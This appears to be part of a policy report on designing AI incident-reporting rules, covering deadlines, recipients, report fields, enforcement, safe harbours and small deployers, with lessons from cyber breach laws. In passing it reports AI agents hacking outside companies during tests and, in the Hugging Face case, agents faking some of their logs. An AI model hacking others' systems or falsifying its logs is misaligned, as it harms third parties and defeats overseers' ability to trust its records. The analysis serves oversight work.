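Requiring companies to report near misses could produce a lot of reports. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI is similar, an agency would receive more than 80 reports of harmless incidents for each report of major harm. Kesari's finding that notices about low-risk breaches may be counterproductive is uncertain, but it is a reason not to publish every near miss. It is a weaker reason not to send them to specialists, whose job is to read them.

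*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a reporting trigger that could also work for capabilities. Developers would write down the claims their case for safety depends on, then report any event that weakens one. If a developer had claimed that its test agents couldn't reach the internet, it would have to report the first agent that did, even if the agent did nothing there. But a developer that made only vague claims would rarely have to report, so this trigger works better as an addition to a fixed list than as a replacement for it.

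### The deadline

Most state breach laws require notice only "without unreasonable delay" or use similar wording. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026) counts 20 states that set a deadline in days, and considers the vaguer standards difficult to enforce. California adopted a 30-day limit in 2025. Kesari found that fixed deadlines reduce identity theft, but an earlier study found the opposite, so their effect is unclear.

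There is better evidence that a short deadline makes companies disclose sooner. In a doctoral thesis, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, Bell (2026) found that companies were more likely to file a Form 8-K about a breach after the SEC's rule, and so disclosed breaches much faster. Their first filings were shorter and less specific, but they followed up more often. Investors reacted more strongly to 8-K filings than to other disclosures of similarly severe breaches. This was true both before and after the rule, so the rule alone can't explain the difference.

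Rules that require fast reports should therefore also require companies to update them. Half of the companies that used Item 1.05 in its first year amended a filing. This lesson should apply to AI with little change, because it doesn't depend on who bears the harm or how many companies there are. California currently makes updates optional.

When the deadline starts also matters. Companies can delay the SEC's deadline by putting off their decision on materiality, but they can't delay New York's that way. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta report that it did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. New York's rule would leave less room for such a delay if the definition of an incident covered hacking another company.

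Developers don't need to know every fact before they report. Sidhu and colleagues describe forms on which the reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown.

Deadlines are harder to set for disclosing capabilities because evidence about them builds up over many tests, often without a clear date of discovery. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports on unreleased models, partly because a deadline tied to a model's release encourages developers to rush their assessments.

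### Who receives the report

Notice to a state regulator is the provision of breach laws best supported by evidence, but regulators and credit agencies already knew how to protect victims of a data breach, whereas a state emergency office may have no similar way to stop a runaway AI agent. Arnold and Llerena worry that reports will sit in state agencies with little authority, and want states to share the reports with the federal government and close allies.

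*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommended a reporting system for harmful AI events and cited CISA's cyber schemes among its models. The federal government has since begun to build one. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process.

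Companies might report more to an agency that can't punish them. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the best-known example, a voluntary aviation reporting system that has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim caution that this success is hard to copy. US railways set up a similar system, also under NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete intensely and might not join either, so a voluntary system would be safer as an addition to a mandatory one.

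Public reports can help people whom an agency might not think to warn, as when OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its old tests.

Companies should also notify victims directly, which breach notification laws require but SB 53 does not necessarily require. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI's first notice to Australia went to a general public inbox. Governments therefore also need a clear place to receive these notices. The US Coast Guard runs a centre that accepts reports of spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, then forwards them to the right agencies. Wei and Heim suggest this kind of single contact point to simplify reporting.

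### What the report contains

There is strong evidence that Item 1C made companies write mostly new text. Haapamäki and Sihvonen found little sign that investors used it, but the evidence for this is weaker.

That finding also matters less for frontier developers. Their reports have many readers besides investors, and specialists can read each one closely. METR, for example, learned a lot from Anthropic's long risk report. But if thousands of deployers had to publish annual AI statements, those statements would probably resemble Item 1C disclosures.

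Fixed fields for dates, numbers and categories may leave less room for boilerplate than narrative text does. This is a reasonable guess, since none of the cyber studies compared the two formats for the same incidents. In Item 1.05 filings, companies reported observable facts more often than material impacts, which require more judgement. That offers some indirect support, though some companies may have had no material impact to report.

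*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also prefers categories to narrative, but to protect privacy. It cites VERIS, a framework for recording cyber incidents, and recommends categories broad enough that each contains several reports. Because there are so few frontier developers, these categories might have to be very broad. Categories can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods of a decade ago would classify most of today's incidents as "other".

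However, they also warn that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative reports. A first report could therefore use fixed fields, with a narrative to follow once the developer has investigated. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the first accounts of the Hugging Face attack left open, many of which would make good fields:

- when the incident began, when the developer detected it and when it ended;
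- whether the developer's own monitoring caught it;
- which safeguards were off, and what instructions the model had;
- whether the developer had seen similar behaviour before;
- whom the developer has told, and whether any harm is continuing.

A regulator could check these answers against the developer's records much more easily than it could check a claim to have "appropriate safeguards".

A standard digital tag would also make it easier to track incidents that companies report under different headings. Dolphin and colleagues needed a language model to find the many cyber incidents that companies had reported outside Item 1.05. If every AI incident report carried the same tag, researchers could count them all.

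### Who checks it

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises California's law for leaving enforcement dependent on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The SEC's experience with its cyber rule shows that a regulator can learn something just by asking, as SEC staff did when they wrote to AT&T. This is one example, but letters take little effort, and an agency that oversees a few frontier developers could question all of them. The cyber rule can't show whether audits would help, because it doesn't require them.

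Outside checks look more valuable for AI than for cybersecurity, because capability tests are harder to interpret than breach reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models.

GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would also specify the data that developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to identify whose agent did what. These last two measures could have helped in the Hugging Face case, in which the victim couldn't at first tell whose agents were involved and the agents had faked some of their logs.

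### Penalties and safe harbours

Cyber evidence provides little guidance on how large fines should be. Companies have filed disclosures under Item 1.05 even though no public account describes an enforcement case under it. One study found that a right to sue greatly reduced repeat breaches, but its estimate is weak. Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, suggests that companies may accept the risk of an attack and insure against it. That would be harder with catastrophic AI risks if, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus, insurers couldn't cover them. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that companies that break the AI Act's reporting rules may face restrictions on distribution, which a developer might fear more than a fine.

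An exemption from disclosure can encourage a useful precaution, but legislators have to define it tightly. The exemption for encrypted data in breach laws may have encouraged hospitals to encrypt more, but some companies did not disclose breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key, according to Wei and Heim, who cite Kesari.

Several AI proposals would protect companies that report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI recommends testing such safe harbours in pilots. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that EU aviation law already combines compulsory reporting with non-punitive treatment of the people who report. The European Commission also says that reporting a serious AI incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing,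 according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

These protections should cover the report, but the developer should remain liable for the harm reported. If a safe harbour also blocked claims by a firm hacked by the developer's agent, that firm would bear its own losses so that the regulator could get information.

### One incident under three rules

Suppose a listed AI developer is worth $500 billion and has $20 billion in annual revenue. On Monday 1 February 2027, it discovers that one of its test agents entered a logistics firm's system eleven days earlier and deleted some records. The damage is $300,000, about eight minutes of the developer's revenue. Nobody is hurt and no personal data leaks.

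Under current law, the developer probably wouldn't have to report this to California unless the agent had deceived the developer in a way the law's deception clause covers. Item 1.05 might not apply either, because it concerns a company's own systems and data.

An investor-materiality rule for AI would make the developer weigh the wider consequences. If it estimated a 1% chance of new restrictions that would cost it $25 billion, the expected loss would be $250 million, or 0.05% of its value, and it could reasonably call the incident immaterial and file nothing. If it decided on Monday 22 February that the incident was material, it would have until Friday 26 February to file.

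A confidential reporting rule with a fixed trigger could cover any unauthorised entry into an outside system, whatever the damage. If the company had to report within 72 hours of discovery, the regulator would hear by Thursday 4 February, and a full report could be due after 30 days. The public would get only an anonymised yearly summary.

A two-tier rule would keep both confidential reports and require prompt notice to the victim and a short public notice after 30 days. The regulator could delay publication if attackers might exploit an unfixed flaw.

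| Who learns | Investor-materiality rule | Fixed-trigger confidential rule | Two-tier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Probably nothing; otherwise the incident and its likely effect on the company, by 26 February | Nothing about this incident | The public notice by 3 March |
| Regulator | Only what investors learn | Basic facts by 4 February, causes and repairs by 3 March | Basic facts by 4 February, causes and repairs by 3 March |
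| Public | Only what investors learn | One more incident in a total, in January 2028 | The developer's name, what the agent did, the damage and the repairs, by 3 March |
| Logistics firm | Only what investors learn | Nothing, unless the regulator tells it | What the agent did in its system, by 4 February |

If the developer were private, the materiality rule would produce no report, while the other two would work as before. The two-tier rule would require more staff, and naming the developer could attract more attention than $300,000 of damage deserves. But the rule would also give other developers a reason to check their own tests in March instead of waiting for a yearly total that might not describe the problem. None of the three rules would have shortened the eleven days the developer took to notice the problem.

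### Does disclosure take the place of safety rules?

Some critics argue that disclosure lets governments avoid stricter regulation, and California's history partly supports them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 and later signed the narrower SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers this a mistake. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the state as choosing transparency over restrictions on capabilities. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

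The cyber evidence supports the critics on one point. Breach notification laws seem to have brought modest improvements, but gains of that size are too small to rely on for preventing a catastrophe.

Disclosure laws don't necessarily prevent stricter ones. The data Vaaler used include separate state laws on data security and disposal, so some states also regulated security directly. U.S. senators are considering both incident reports and a duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm, according to Merken and Scarcella. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws. That argument works only if the reports contain useful evidence, but California's definition seems to have excluded the incidents that legislators most need to understand.

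### The burden on small deployers

According to Haapamäki and Sihvonen, the US Small Business Administration's advocacy office warned the SEC that its cyber rule would burden smaller companies most. The first Item 1C statements support this concern, since the smallest listed companies wrote more than half as much as the largest. These statements had little visible effect on investors, so there is no good case for requiring a dentist who uses an AI booking system to write a similar statement about AI risks every year.

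But exempting small deployers from all reporting would hide failures that only they or their customers can see. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Wei and Heim describe a European survey in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time.

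A small deployer could therefore send its supplier a one-page form, copied automatically to the regulator, and leave the technical analysis to the supplier. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, would also support voluntary reports from the public.

### Whether companies stop looking

A reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for problems. In Arnold and Llerena's AI example, if only a risk assessment triggers a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a developer has a reason to do fewer of them or do them badly.

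Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its old test logs contain an unreported break-in. Searching them costs $100,000, and reporting a break-in would cost $5 million in legal fees and lost business, so the expected cost of searching is $1.1 million. If the developer doesn't search and there was a break-in, there is a 10% chance that outsiders will expose it, which would cost the developer $20 million. The expected cost of not searching is therefore $400,000, so the developer can expect to save $700,000 by not searching.

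A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $1 million would reduce the expected cost of searching to $300,000, which would make searching the cheaper choice. Outside investigators could also change the decision. If they raised the chance of exposure to 30%, the expected cost of not searching would be $1.2 million.

Evidence on breach notification laws suggests that many companies respond by improving their security. Some may still choose not to look for incidents they would have to disclose, and researchers can't easily identify those companies. Legislators could address this more directly by requiring frontier developers to keep their test logs and search them regularly. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts took only weeks, so the largest developers could probably meet such a requirement.
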